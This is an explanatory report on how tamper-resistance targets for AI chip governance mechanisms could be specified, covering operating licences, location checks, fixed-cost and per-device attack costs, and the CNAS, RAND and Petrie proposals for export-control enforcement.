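# Tamper-resistance targets proposed for AI chip governance mechanisms

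## What a tamper-resistance target has to state

AI companies train and run their largest models on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators, which they buy by the thousand. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the typical case of Meta, which used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a Llama 3 model. Very few firms can manufacture such chips, so those firms are an obvious place for governments to apply pressure. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. But export controls alone don't let anyone check where a chip goes after the sale or who ends up using it, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

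Several research groups have therefore proposed building the control into the hardware. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. The chip's owner may not want this function, and if they can easily remove it, the mechanism is worth very little. A proposal of this kind therefore needs a *tamper-resistance target*, a stated level of attack that the mechanism must withstand or reveal.

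Four mechanisms come up repeatedly. An *operating licence* is a signed, expiring authorisation without which the chip stops or slows down. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares it to the product licence that unlocks commercial software. A *location check* gives an authority evidence of roughly where a chip is. *Remote attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its own state or software, which lets an outsider confirm, for instance, that the chip is running approved firmware. An *off-switch* disables the chip. In practice it tends to work like a licence because, as Petrie explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The chip therefore has to stop by itself whenever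 fresh permission fails to arrive.

### The owner as attacker

The owner of a secure device ordinarily wants it to stay secure. A bank, for example, buys a hardware security module, a hardened box for its encryption keys, to keep those keys secret. It worries about physical attacks by someone like a dishonest maintenance engineer, which are already hard to prevent. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the engineer's opportunity as a short time with the box, next to a guard who doesn't understand the work.

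Chip governance is a harder case because the users themselves could be the attackers, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. They keep the chips in their own buildings under their own guards, and they can ruin a few dozen in a laboratory while learning how to attack the rest. They also have years to do this. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that an older generation of chips stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation comes out.

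Existing chips have security features, but CNAS warns that firms don't typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, Nvidia built the H100's protections for clouds in which many customers share the hardware, and they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

The nearest precedents are consumer products such as printer cartridges, game consoles and pay-TV cards, whose customers own the product and have a reason to tamper with it. Pay-TV shows most clearly how much security depends on attackers' motives. In 1986 a salesman assured Anderson, then working at a bank, that smartcards were secure, and for some years no serious attacker tested the claim. A person who hacked the SIM card in his own phone could only charge calls to his own account. Then in 1993 satellite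 broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers in Germany had no legal way to buy, and many engineering students began trying to break the cards. A clean security record is weak evidence of security until somebody has a reason to attack, and people who want restricted computing power have a stronger reason than those who wanted to watch *Star Trek*.

### Resistance, evidence and response

A *tamper-resistant* device makes physical interference difficult. A *tamper-evident* device leaves traces of tampering that an inspector can find. A *tamper-responsive* device detects tampering and reacts, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip. These ideas are much older than computers. Couriers once carried paper encryption keys in "tattle-tale containers" that showed signs of opening, and some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case.

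Which property a mechanism needs depends on what the authority can do after the owner tampers with it. Evidence of tampering helps only if someone inspects for it and the owner minds being caught. It can therefore deter a *covert adversary*, an owner who will tamper only if it is likely to go unnoticed, but not an *overt adversary*, who tampers openly. Petrie and Aarne build their flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposal around this difference. The design puts the AI chip in a *secure enclosure*, a physical barrier that reveals or reacts to intrusion. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what the chips have done, but for a promise about future use, they want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can bypass the rules.

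Erasing a chip's keys is different from disabling the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), intrusion always wipes the secrets, but permanent disablement is optional. A chip that has lost its signing key can no longer produce convincing statements about itself, but it may still compute. That could be enough for a usage report, but it isn't for an operating licence.

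Tamper responses can also trigger by mistake. Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and a device that destroys itself when frozen can't be shipped reliably through normal distribution. An operator with 16,000 chips would notice even a low rate of false alarms, so a target that demands a very sensitive enclosure also burdens honest owners.

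Some proposals use the word "tamper-proof" instead. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) calls it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. The goal is clear, but no experiment could confirm that a device meets it, because a failed attack shows only that one team failed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited. Testers at least have something to try when a target states its limits.

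### The parts of a target

A tamper-resistance target has to start by specifying which attackers the mechanism must resist. An *attacker tier* is a class of attackers defined by skill, equipment, staff or budget. IBM proposed a well-known set in 1991, running from clever outsiders through knowledgeable insiders to funded organisations. Ansari's tiers are commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. Labels like these become outdated without numbers. Anderson observes that clever outsiders now rent the equipment that once distinguished funded organisations, and that a focused ion beam workstation, an advanced tool used in chip-testing laboratories, costs about a hundred dollars an hour. So the target should name the tier and list the attacker's budget, time in months and equipment.

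The target should also state what access the attacker has. An employee who can only log in remotely, an owner with a laboratory, and a government that helped design the chip pose different problems. Petrie and Aarne warn that states a treaty is supposed to restrain may help design and manufacture the hardware that verifies compliance, and could introduce subtle weaknesses.

A target also has to state what the attacker wants and how many devices they must compromise to get it. An attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but might need to modify thousands or millions to escape licensing. The same enclosure could therefore be adequate against licence evasion but useless against weight theft. Petrie states several of these parts together, which is far more informative than "secure against sophisticated actors".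 His primary attacker is a well-funded non-state group with significant hardware expertise, for example a clandestine $1 billion project, that is trying to unlock chips covertly and at scale. His security goal concerns unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

The last part of a target is the test, which is usually certification. Certificates tend to cover less than buyers think. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. IBM's 4758 module earned the highest, but its certificate covered only the hardware. Anderson's group never found a way to attack that hardware, but they extracted secrets through flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it.

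The Clipper chip is a closer parallel to AI chip governance because the state wanted to put a function inside hardware that other people would own. The US government proposed it in 1993 as an encryption chip with built-in access for the FBI. It was said at the time to withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary". Anderson tried repeatedly to get a sample but never did. Almost as soon as the chip reached the market, the researcher Matt Blaze found a weakness in its protocol that defeated the FBI's access without breaking the tamper resistance, so Clipper would still have met a target that covered only the casing.

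CNAS recommends bug bounties (public prizes for finding vulnerabilities) and *red teams* (specialists hired to attack a system to measure its security), which are more convincing tests. There are also methods for scoring how difficult an attack is. Whatever the method, the testers need roughly the same resources as the attacker defined in the target. Otherwise, their failure to break the system is weak evidence that it meets the target.

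A complete target, with figures invented for illustration, might read: "A company with $20 million, six months, rented laboratory equipment and 200 expendable chips must not be able to run 10,000 chips without licences. Before anyone relies on the mechanism, an independent red team with the same resources must have tried to do this and failed."

### Fixed cost and per-device cost

An attacker's spending falls into two parts. The *fixed cost* is what the attacker spends once to find and develop a working attack. The *per-device cost* is what the attacker spends on each further chip once the attack is known. In the simplest form:

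total cost = fixed cost + (number of chips × per-device cost)

In another example with invented figures, defeating either of two mechanisms has a fixed cost of $1 million. Beyond that, the first costs $50 per chip to defeat and the second costs $5,000.

| Chips unlocked | Total at $50 a chip | Total at $5,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,050 | $1,005,000 |
| 10,000 | $1.5 million ($150 each) | $51 million ($5,100 each) |
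| 100,000 | $6 million ($60 each) | $501 million ($5,010 each) |

Both mechanisms can fairly be described as costing a million dollars to break. They are equivalent for an attacker who wants one secret from one chip, but the second costs 34 times as much for an attacker who wants a fleet of 10,000 chips. A red team that breaks a single sample and reports a cost of a million dollars hasn't established which of the two mechanisms it attacked.

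Anderson gives a real case of the same split. By his account, reverse-engineering firms in China charged about 30 cents per logic gate, so an attacker could buy a complete working simulation of a typical 100,000-gate smartcard for $30,000. After that, the only cost for each further card of the same type was reading out its memory. How far that second figure falls depends heavily on the system's design. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so a single successful attack let a pirate make counterfeits in bulk, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can loot only that one account.

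The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that one attacker bears the whole fixed cost, when a successful attacker might sell the method to other owners and spread the cost over all their chips. It also leaves out failures. Suppose an attempt costs $50 but destroys the chip one time in ten, and the chip is worth $30,000. On average, ten attempts unlock nine chips and destroy one, which costs $30,500 in total, or about $3,400 per unlocked chip. Making failures this expensive is a large part of what a tamper response can achieve against a fleet owner, and it doesn't require defeating every attempt.

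The per-device cost of attacking a well-protected AI chip is currently largely a matter of judgement. Ansari thinks that even a highly capable state would find it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne expect that nation-states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, and find the marginal cost per device difficult to estimate. These views are compatible, but neither includes a figure for the per-device cost, which a target for a whole fleet needs. Software flaws are a separate concern because an owner who finds one in the mechanism's firmware may be able to exploit it on every chip at almost no cost.

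### Four kinds of duration

The literature gives several durations that are easy to confuse, and only the time to break measures how long a defence holds. In 2007 Anderson wrote that an attacker on a good smartcard could face a year's delay and a budget of over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019 he thought the attackers were starting to catch up. Like the cost, the time to break has a one-off part for finding the method and a further part for each chip. If the method takes a year to find and then an hour to apply to each chip (invented figures), one workstation needs another 417 days to get through 10,000 chips, while ten workstations need about six weeks.

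Development time is how long the defenders need to build the protection. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that a less secure licensing scheme, relying only on new firmware, could be ready within a year. These figures do not measure how long a chip would resist tampering by its owner.

A sensor has to react before an intruder reaches the keys or the control logic. This reaction time is much shorter than the months an intruder might spend preparing, and doesn't depend on them. Petrie and Aarne put active sensing at close to a millisecond. An enclosure that instead derives its secret key from its own physical irregularities, so that damage spoils the key, might need seconds, which they consider possibly too slow for some attacks.

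Finally, an operating licence has a validity period. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt legitimate work. Suppose an authority stops renewing a company's three-day licences, and the company needs a year to develop a bypass. The chips run for up to three more days and stand idle for the rest of the year. After that, the company can run them for as long as it likes, because the bypass makes the expiry date irrelevant. Shortening the licence to one day would remove up to two days of use at the start, but the company would still need a year to develop the bypass.

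## Adversarial settings in the Center for a New American Security reports

CNAS and another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, released *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers in January 2024. The report argues that export controls broad enough to work cost American chip firms sales and push foreign firms towards other suppliers, and that smugglers get chips past them anyway. If chips could enforce the terms of their own export licences, it argues, the government could restrict particular users and uses more precisely. The same hardware might later help AI developers prove that they are keeping to an international agreement.

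How much protection a governance mechanism needs depends on who owns the chip. Aarne, Fist and Withers use "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an otherwise friendly company that wants to avoid a regulation. They distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and hold that the defences a chip needs depend on the setting.

### The security module

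The design centres on a *security module*, a hardened component proposed for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software. Where the rules require an operating licence, it also checks that the chip has its own current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

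Blocking out-of-date firmware also serves a security purpose, because owners must install the manufacturer's patches for flaws in the mechanism's software or lose the use of their chips. This works only for flaws the manufacturer knows about, and only while the module itself is intact. An owner who finds a flaw and keeps it secret can exploit it until someone else finds it too.

For usage reports, the design relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected region of the processor that shields the data and programs inside it. A developer could use it to show how much computation a training run used, or which dataset, without handing over the data. The recipient can believe the report as long as the developer can't forge it. According to the paper, none of this requires secret monitoring of users or a back door in the chip.

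Much of the technology already exists in some form. iPhones refuse to install unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres for signs of compromise, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in players' computers to prevent cheating. Nvidia's AI training chips already contain secure cryptographic modules, according to a press article that CNAS (2024) carried. The same article describes a demonstration built in November 2023 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security, which used the security module of an Intel processor. These examples show that the functions work, but they are weaker evidence that the mechanisms would resist tampering by a chip's owner. Google wants its own checks to succeed, and someone cheating at a video game has much less to spend than a company trying to disable the controls on 10,000 AI chips.

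### The three settings

The adversarial settings are defined by how much an attacker will spend and how much they mind being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* quotes these definitions.

| Setting | Spending on the attack | Attitude to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very averse |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Still avoids it |
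| Openly adversarial | Very significant | Indifferent |

Adversaries act in secret in both the minimally and covertly adversarial settings, but their budgets differ. In the openly adversarial setting, they act openly. A cloud company that would break the rules if doing so were cheap and safe might belong in the minimally adversarial setting. A firm with a secret, well-funded programme to unlock its chips would be covertly adversarial, and a government that no longer cares about US disapproval would be openly adversarial.

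In both settings, the owner has the chips in their own building, but a covert adversary can use that access less freely than an overt one. A covert adversary has to leave a chip looking untouched or keep it away from inspectors. An overt adversary doesn't mind being caught, so they can wreck the casing, and they give up only if the tampered chip no longer computes or costs too much to get working.

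The settings leave out an attacker who has little money and doesn't mind being caught. Chip smuggling probably attracts such people. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a December 2024 CNAS working paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, reports that a smuggler can typically set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose and blacklist one. The person behind a shell company therefore loses little when an inspector finds a tampered chip. They couldn't afford to develop an attack, but they might buy one, and a defence designed for a minimally adversarial setting would then face an attack developed by someone with a much larger budget.

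### From firmware licences to tamper-proofing

Aarne, Fist and Withers propose introducing the defences in stages, so that unfinished ones can be of some use while research continues. The stages match the settings fairly well. A licence in firmware might be enough for a minimally adversarial owner, tamper evidence suits a covertly adversarial one, and an openly adversarial one needs something close to tamper-proofing.

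In the short term, manufacturers would put an early form of operating licence into the firmware of exported chips and tie it to the terms of the export licence. The report suggests this as an "additional cautionary measure" for sales already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Since those chips would go abroad anyway, even a weak operating licence is better than none. This argument fails if officials begin to approve riskier sales because the chips have operating licences.

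A firmware licence also needs rollback protection, which stops an owner from going back to older firmware that lacks the licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this critical if firmware-based rules are to change over time. Nvidia's latest data-centre chips have rollback protection and verify their firmware, but Fist, Burga and Chilukuri think these features probably aren't robust against someone with physical access to the chip.

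The next step is to make chips tamper-evident, which the January report calls promising and relatively feasible. According to the report, this could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. The report also calls for a way to track who owns each data-centre chip, so that inspectors know where to look.

How well tamper evidence deters an owner depends on how often the "occasional" inspections happen. Suppose, for illustration, that inspections are yearly and a forbidden training run takes three months. An owner who tampers with the chips just after one inspection could finish the run about nine months before the next. An owner who fears punishment may still hold back, because the traces will be there when the inspector returns. But one who wants the model badly enough might accept the punishment, which would make the setting openly adversarial without any change in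 the hardware. An authority that relies on tamper evidence is therefore also assuming that the owner's incentives will stay the same for as long as the chips remain useful.

A reported smuggling case in CNAS's December paper illustrates another weakness of inspections. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Tamper-evident casings wouldn't have exposed the scheme during the visit if nobody had tampered with the chips yet. A second visit would have found the chips missing, but by then the new owner could have been using them for months.

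For later generations of chips, Aarne, Fist and Withers want firms to harden the hardware further and work towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections become "less necessary". This stage places the heaviest demands on the chip because there may be no inspector to make up for its failures. They still seem to expect some inspections, since they write "less necessary" rather than "unnecessary".

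### The development estimate

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with "as little as 18 months" of involved technical effort, though it could take up to four years. This estimate covers development time, not how long the finished product would withstand an owner's attempts to break it.

The estimate is based on the judgement that today's AI chips already have some of the necessary components, and that firms could probably close the gaps with moderate effort by extending functions they already ship. The main technical challenge is hardware security, particularly tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. The report's summary gives the range without a calculation or a breakdown by stage. Anyone planning a rollout therefore can't tell from the summary whether tamper evidence might take 18 months and tamper-proofing the full four years, or whether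 the range reflects uncertainty about the whole project.

The estimated development time also depends on what "adequate" means. A firm will presumably finish sooner if it has to withstand an attacker with a budget of $1 million rather than $1 billion. Nobody can properly check the estimate without knowing the target.

Later publications give similar timelines, but they don't independently confirm the earlier ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that trusted execution environments would take one to four years, and it lists the January 2024 report as previous work. It adds that new chips may be necessary, because it is unclear how well current versions resist an adversary. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy memo, proposes staggering firms' compliance dates because some mechanisms could work with little delay while others may need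 years of research. The work could take a long time partly because AI chips need heavy cooling and very fast connections to one another, and as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out, these have to pass between the inside and the outside of any enclosure.

The 18-month and four-year periods start when firms commit engineers to the work, so the report's publication date doesn't tell us when to expect a hardened chip. Counted from publication, the periods would end in July 2025 and January 2028, but in December 2024 Fist, Burga and Chilukuri were still asking the government to fund the research, possibly through a "grand challenge" to develop secure mechanisms.

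### Whether a setting amounts to a target

Specifying an adversarial setting rules out some designs, since firmware alone would be a poor choice against an overt adversary, but it doesn't establish when a defence is good enough. Two engineers asked to secure a chip for a covertly adversarial setting could reasonably design against different attackers, one a company that would spend $1 million and the other a company that would spend $100 million. They might also disagree about detection. One might think an inspector should find nine in ten tampered chips, while the other might accept one in ten, on the theory that a single discovery is enough to ruin the owner.

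Aarne, Fist and Withers leave that decision to the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The department would develop the required feature sets from specific threat models for different export contexts, with help from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Firms that installed the features would receive "advance export market commitments", or promises about future access to foreign markets. The department might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or to stop refusing licences by default for lower-risk customers in China. The government wouldn't need to spend public money on this, because firms would do the work to recover sales they now lose to the controls.

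The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would handle the testing through red teams and bug bounties. The proposed first step is a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security of today's AI chips. Export licences would vary by destination according to a chip's security features, so that the government could rely on the mechanisms in less adversarial settings first.

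There are arguments for leaving the target open. Intelligence agencies probably know far more than a think tank about what a foreign laboratory can do to a chip, and they can't publish most of it. A single figure also wouldn't suit every market, since one set for sales in the Netherlands would be too low for China, and one set for China would burden Dutch customers for very little benefit. There was also little testing to base a number on, so a dollar figure published in January 2024 would have been mostly a guess, and readers might have taken it for a measurement.

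These are good reasons not to publish a final number, but the delay causes problems. A chip can have every feature on a list, such as a tamper-evident casing, and still be easy to break. The Commerce Department would still have to answer the deferred question of how well each feature must work. Until it does, a chip firm can't tell how much to spend on the casing. Firms that want access to export markets also have an interest in an undemanding list, and officials would find it easier to resist them if someone had already published a standard.

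Red teams and prizes can't set the standard either, because somebody has to decide beforehand which result counts as a pass. If a $100,000 prize (again an invented figure) went unclaimed for a year, the reason might only be that nobody who could break the chip thought $100,000 was worth the effort. A smuggler with 10,000 locked chips would have much more to gain. Even if a red team's attack succeeded, estimating what an attack on a fleet would cost would take further analysis.

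Aarne, Fist and Withers could have settled the form of the target without setting the numbers, for example by asking the department to state, for each export context, the attacker's budget, the time available, the number of chips and the acceptable chance of missing the tampering. Petrie later gave provisional figures for the budget and the number of chips.

### What the December 2024 working paper changes

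Fist, Burga and Chilukuri summarise the earlier work and add recommendations. They use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism", which a RAND paper on export licensing had introduced in January. They keep the principle that the necessary defences depend on context, but they omit the three named settings from the main text and appendix. When they discuss which chips are safe to export, they refer to "untrusted or semitrusted buyers", which is closer to the decision a licensing official has to make.

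The most important change between the two papers is in how tamper-resistant an enclosure has to be. The January report looks ahead to full tamper-proofing, whereas the December paper says that enclosures "don't need to be completely tamper-proof to be useful". They can deter an owner if tampering is "expensive enough" or risks destroying the chip. This economic standard could in principle be expressed as a number, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives one.

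As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose a chip without a valid licence is worth $5,000 to a smuggler and an unlocked one is worth $40,000. Tampering then pays if it costs less than $35,000 a chip, including the chip's share of the fixed cost and of the losses from chips destroyed in the process. For 10,000 chips, the break-even point is $350 million. An enclosure that pushed the total cost above this should deter a smuggler motivated by profit. It might not deter a government that can't buy enough chips at any price, because a chip's resale value is a poor guide to what such a government would pay to use it.

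The number of chips an attacker needs also falls over time. The December paper points out that chips and algorithms both improve, so a developer needs less hardware to reach any given dangerous capability. At $5,000 per device, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $50 million on top of the fixed cost. If 1,000 chips are enough a few years later, the $50 million falls to $5 million, even though each chip is as hard to break as before. A target based on the number of chips therefore needs regular revision.

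The paper counts insiders at American AI companies and data centres, as well as foreign adversaries holding smuggled chips, among the attackers with physical access. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri argue that research on hardware security would serve both AI companies and governments, because much of their threat model is the same. This is a good argument for funding the research together but a weaker one for adopting a single target, since people stealing model weights and people smuggling chips need to break very different numbers of devices.

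Some of the mechanisms in the paper add to what must be protected. An operating licence could expire after an authorised amount of work instead of on a set date, at which point the chip would slow down or turn off. The counter that measures the work then needs as much protection as the licence check, because an owner who can hold the count down can keep using the chip indefinitely. *Bandwidth bottlenecking* limits fast communication to a certain number of chips, to prevent buyers from building a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. An owner gains almost nothing by freeing a single chip from this limit and would have to free a large part of the cluster, so the cost of tampering with each chip matters a great deal.

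The report recommends that policymakers use mechanisms that are ready now, such as checking which country a chip is in, while funding research on mechanisms for higher-stakes uses. In its example of a licensing rule, the Commerce Department could keep its presumption of approval for sales of chips with secure location verification to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and presume denial for chips without it. Such a rule would need a definition of "secure" that licensing officials could apply, because large sales would depend on it.

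The report proposes drawing such definitions from technical standards. It cites FIPS 140-3, the current version of FIPS 140, and calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to collate existing standards and fill the gaps where these don't suit hardware-enabled mechanisms. A standard is more useful to engineers than a named setting because it gives them requirements they can pass or fail. But someone would still have to establish which FIPS level, if any, is enough against a chip owner with $10 million and several hundred chips to spare.

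NIST has since released a draft that analyses threats and security gaps in the infrastructure companies use to train and run AI models, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Protecting a data centre on its operator's behalf is related to, but different from, preventing that operator from tampering with a chip.

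## Export licensing and chip location checks

A government that would otherwise block a chip's export might allow it if the chip could limit what its buyer does with it. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues published in January 2024, discusses mechanisms that could exempt American-designed chips from the export classifications for advanced AI hardware. A buyer who defeated such a mechanism would have an unrestricted chip that the government had allowed out of the country only because it was restricted.

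RAND's two mechanisms are offline licensing and fixed sets of chips. Gabriel Kulp, the RAND paper's lead author, later described both with Aidan O'Gara and others in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

### Licences and fixed sets

Under *offline licensing*, a chip's operating licence expires after a set amount of work, and the chip needs no live connection to the licensing authority. A meter measures the work as running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, and a throttling mechanism slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. An owner gains as much by disabling the throttling as by forging licences or stopping the meter from advancing, so the licence, meter and throttling mechanism all need protection.

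Intel's On Demand service already uses a similar scheme, selling customers licences that unlock extra functions on their processors. This shows that licensing can work commercially, but a smuggler who broke an export licence would gain the use of a whole AI chip rather than just an extra feature.

A *fixed set* applies bandwidth bottlenecking to a group of chips, or pod, chosen in advance. Connections are fast inside the pod and very limited outside it, so a buyer can't easily join many pods into one large cluster. The chips should also test for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip in the pod, and disable themselves if they find any.

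O'Gara and colleagues warn that compromising a small number of devices in a cluster might be enough to link pods that are supposed to be separate, which would let the owner escape a limit like this. Suppose 10,000 chips sit in 40 pods of 250, and tampering costs $5,000 per device (all invented figures). On top of the fixed cost, tampering with every chip would cost $50 million, while tampering with one per pod would cost $200,000. A fixed set therefore needs much stronger protection per device than a licence does to impose the same total cost on the attacker.

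A stronger casing would do little to solve two further problems. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so they must be replaceable, and an attacker could try to abuse the replacement procedure. Developers are also getting better at training models over slow connections. If they get good enough, an owner could train across several pods without tampering with anything. This second problem affects licences and location checks less because they don't depend on how the chips communicate.

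### Petrie's firmware licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes a specific licensing design that a manufacturer might deliver to existing chips as an update. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that states a number of clock cycles, the chip it is for and the licence's serial number. When the chip starts up, it looks for an unused licence, checks the signature, records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance. The allowance counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another licence.

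Petrie goes through the ways an owner might try to get around this. The table groups the main ones by class.

| Class of attack | Defence | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or outdated firmware | The chip accepts only signed firmware above a minimum version | No exploitable flaw in any version it still accepts |
| Counterfeit licences | The chip checks the regulator's signature | The regulator keeping its signing key secret |
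| Reuse of a licence | The chip records which licences it has used | Memory that the owner can't rewrite |
| One licence on many chips | Each licence names one chip | An identity number that the owner can't change |
| Meter tampering | The chip compares several meters | The owner failing to falsify them consistently |
| Avoiding the check or the halt | Varies with the chip's design | Details that only the manufacturer has |

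The first four defences are ordinary security engineering, and Petrie thinks they would make the corresponding attacks difficult. He is less confident about the last two. He calls meter tampering "difficult to prevent in general", and he can't specify a defence for the halting mechanism without knowing how a particular chip would implement it. He concedes that, without new hardware, the whole scheme remains vulnerable to physical attack.

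Petrie supports using it anyway because, following Kulp and colleagues, he thinks it matters most to stop attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. He says physical attacks "might require expensive equipment" and could be hard to carry out reliably on so many. The first point concerns fixed cost and the second per-device cost, but he doesn't estimate either cost or the time to break. The three months he allows for a proof of concept, and six for a more robust version, are development times.

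The need for expensive equipment may not deter a large smuggling operation. The US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An attack with a fixed cost of $20 million (an invented figure) would add 2 per cent to the cost of the goods for a ring handling $1 billion of chips.

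The cost per device then matters most, and there is some evidence that physical work on thousands of boards is practical. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. The workers were rearranging components, which is probably much easier than defeating a security feature. Still, the reports suggest that having to work on each board individually may not prevent hardware modification at scale.

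Petrie's design is also limited by the memory available to record used licences. The safest kind has bits that can change only once, and he guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them to spare. His example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days, so running continuously for four years would take about 215 licences. If each licence used up one bit, covering those four years would require licences that last about 15 days with 100 spare bits, or seven weeks with 30.

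Longer licences delay enforcement, because an owner whom the regulator has cut off can keep using the chip until the last licence runs out. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more. A chip with no suitable memory could instead request new permission every time it starts, which removes the need to trust a local record but makes the system more complicated.

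Some threats lie outside the chip. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences that every chip would accept, and a bribed employee at the manufacturer could approve firmware with a back door. Either attack could unlock a whole fleet of chips. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. As with the Clipper chip, a target limited to physical attacks would not cover either threat.

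Petrie rates tamper evidence and tamper-proofing as of medium importance, below firmware verification and secure memory. This ranking would be poor for a permanent scheme, but it makes sense for a stopgap that should be ready within a year. He expects better-protected hardware to replace the stopgap after two to four years. In a later design, he spreads the licence check across thousands of places on the chip.

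### Resistance to states

O'Gara and colleagues set a higher requirement. They want protection against physical and non-intrusive attacks by well-resourced actors, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". They reason that hardware-enabled mechanisms might be most valuable where nobody can rely on the law, for example between governments that have agreed to limit AI development. A government that secretly evaded such an agreement might gain a military advantage.

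The phrase names an attacker tier, but "potentially" leaves open whether a mechanism has to resist attackers at that level. State-level actors also vary widely in capability. An enclosure that stopped a small country's security service might barely delay a major power with its own chip industry.

The definitions from O'Gara and colleagues are more useful for setting a target. They call a measure tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant if it raises the cost beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. "Tamper-proof" therefore means secure against a particular list of attackers, not unbreakable by anyone, and a red team could test the claim once somebody had written down the attackers and their budgets. They don't specify either. Their chapters on the mechanisms and on physical tampering describe classes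 of attack but don't estimate what they would cost.

They explain why a price would be hard to give today. Much of the research on protecting hardware from tampering concerns low-power devices such as smartcards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. Researchers haven't extensively tested the known protections on such chips, and may struggle to do so without the manufacturers' cooperation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing on reprogrammable chips first, though the results might not hold for actual AI chips.

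Technical trends both raise and lower the cost of an attack. Laboratory equipment for imaging and altering chips is getting cheaper, and chipmakers need tools that can inspect and modify a finished chip. But the features on a chip are shrinking and the layers above them are multiplying, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the right spot. Any cost estimate would therefore need to specify a date and a chip model.

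O'Gara and colleagues also see some protection in how quickly AI chips become obsolete. If a chip lasts about three years and manufacturers fix each generation's flaws in the next, attackers must develop a new attack for each generation. The benefit depends on how long that takes. An attacker who needs two years gets one year of use from a three-year chip, while one who needs six months gets two and a half. Breaking the second generation would probably cost less than breaking the first, since the team would already have experience and a laboratory.

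### What a location check proves

O'Gara and colleagues describe a location check in which servers at known locations, called *landmarks*, send the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and each landmark measures how long the reply takes. An attacker who defeats the check can sell or use the chip in a forbidden country while the regulator believes it is still where it should be.

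The timing works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, whatever produced the reply is at most 600 km away. Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

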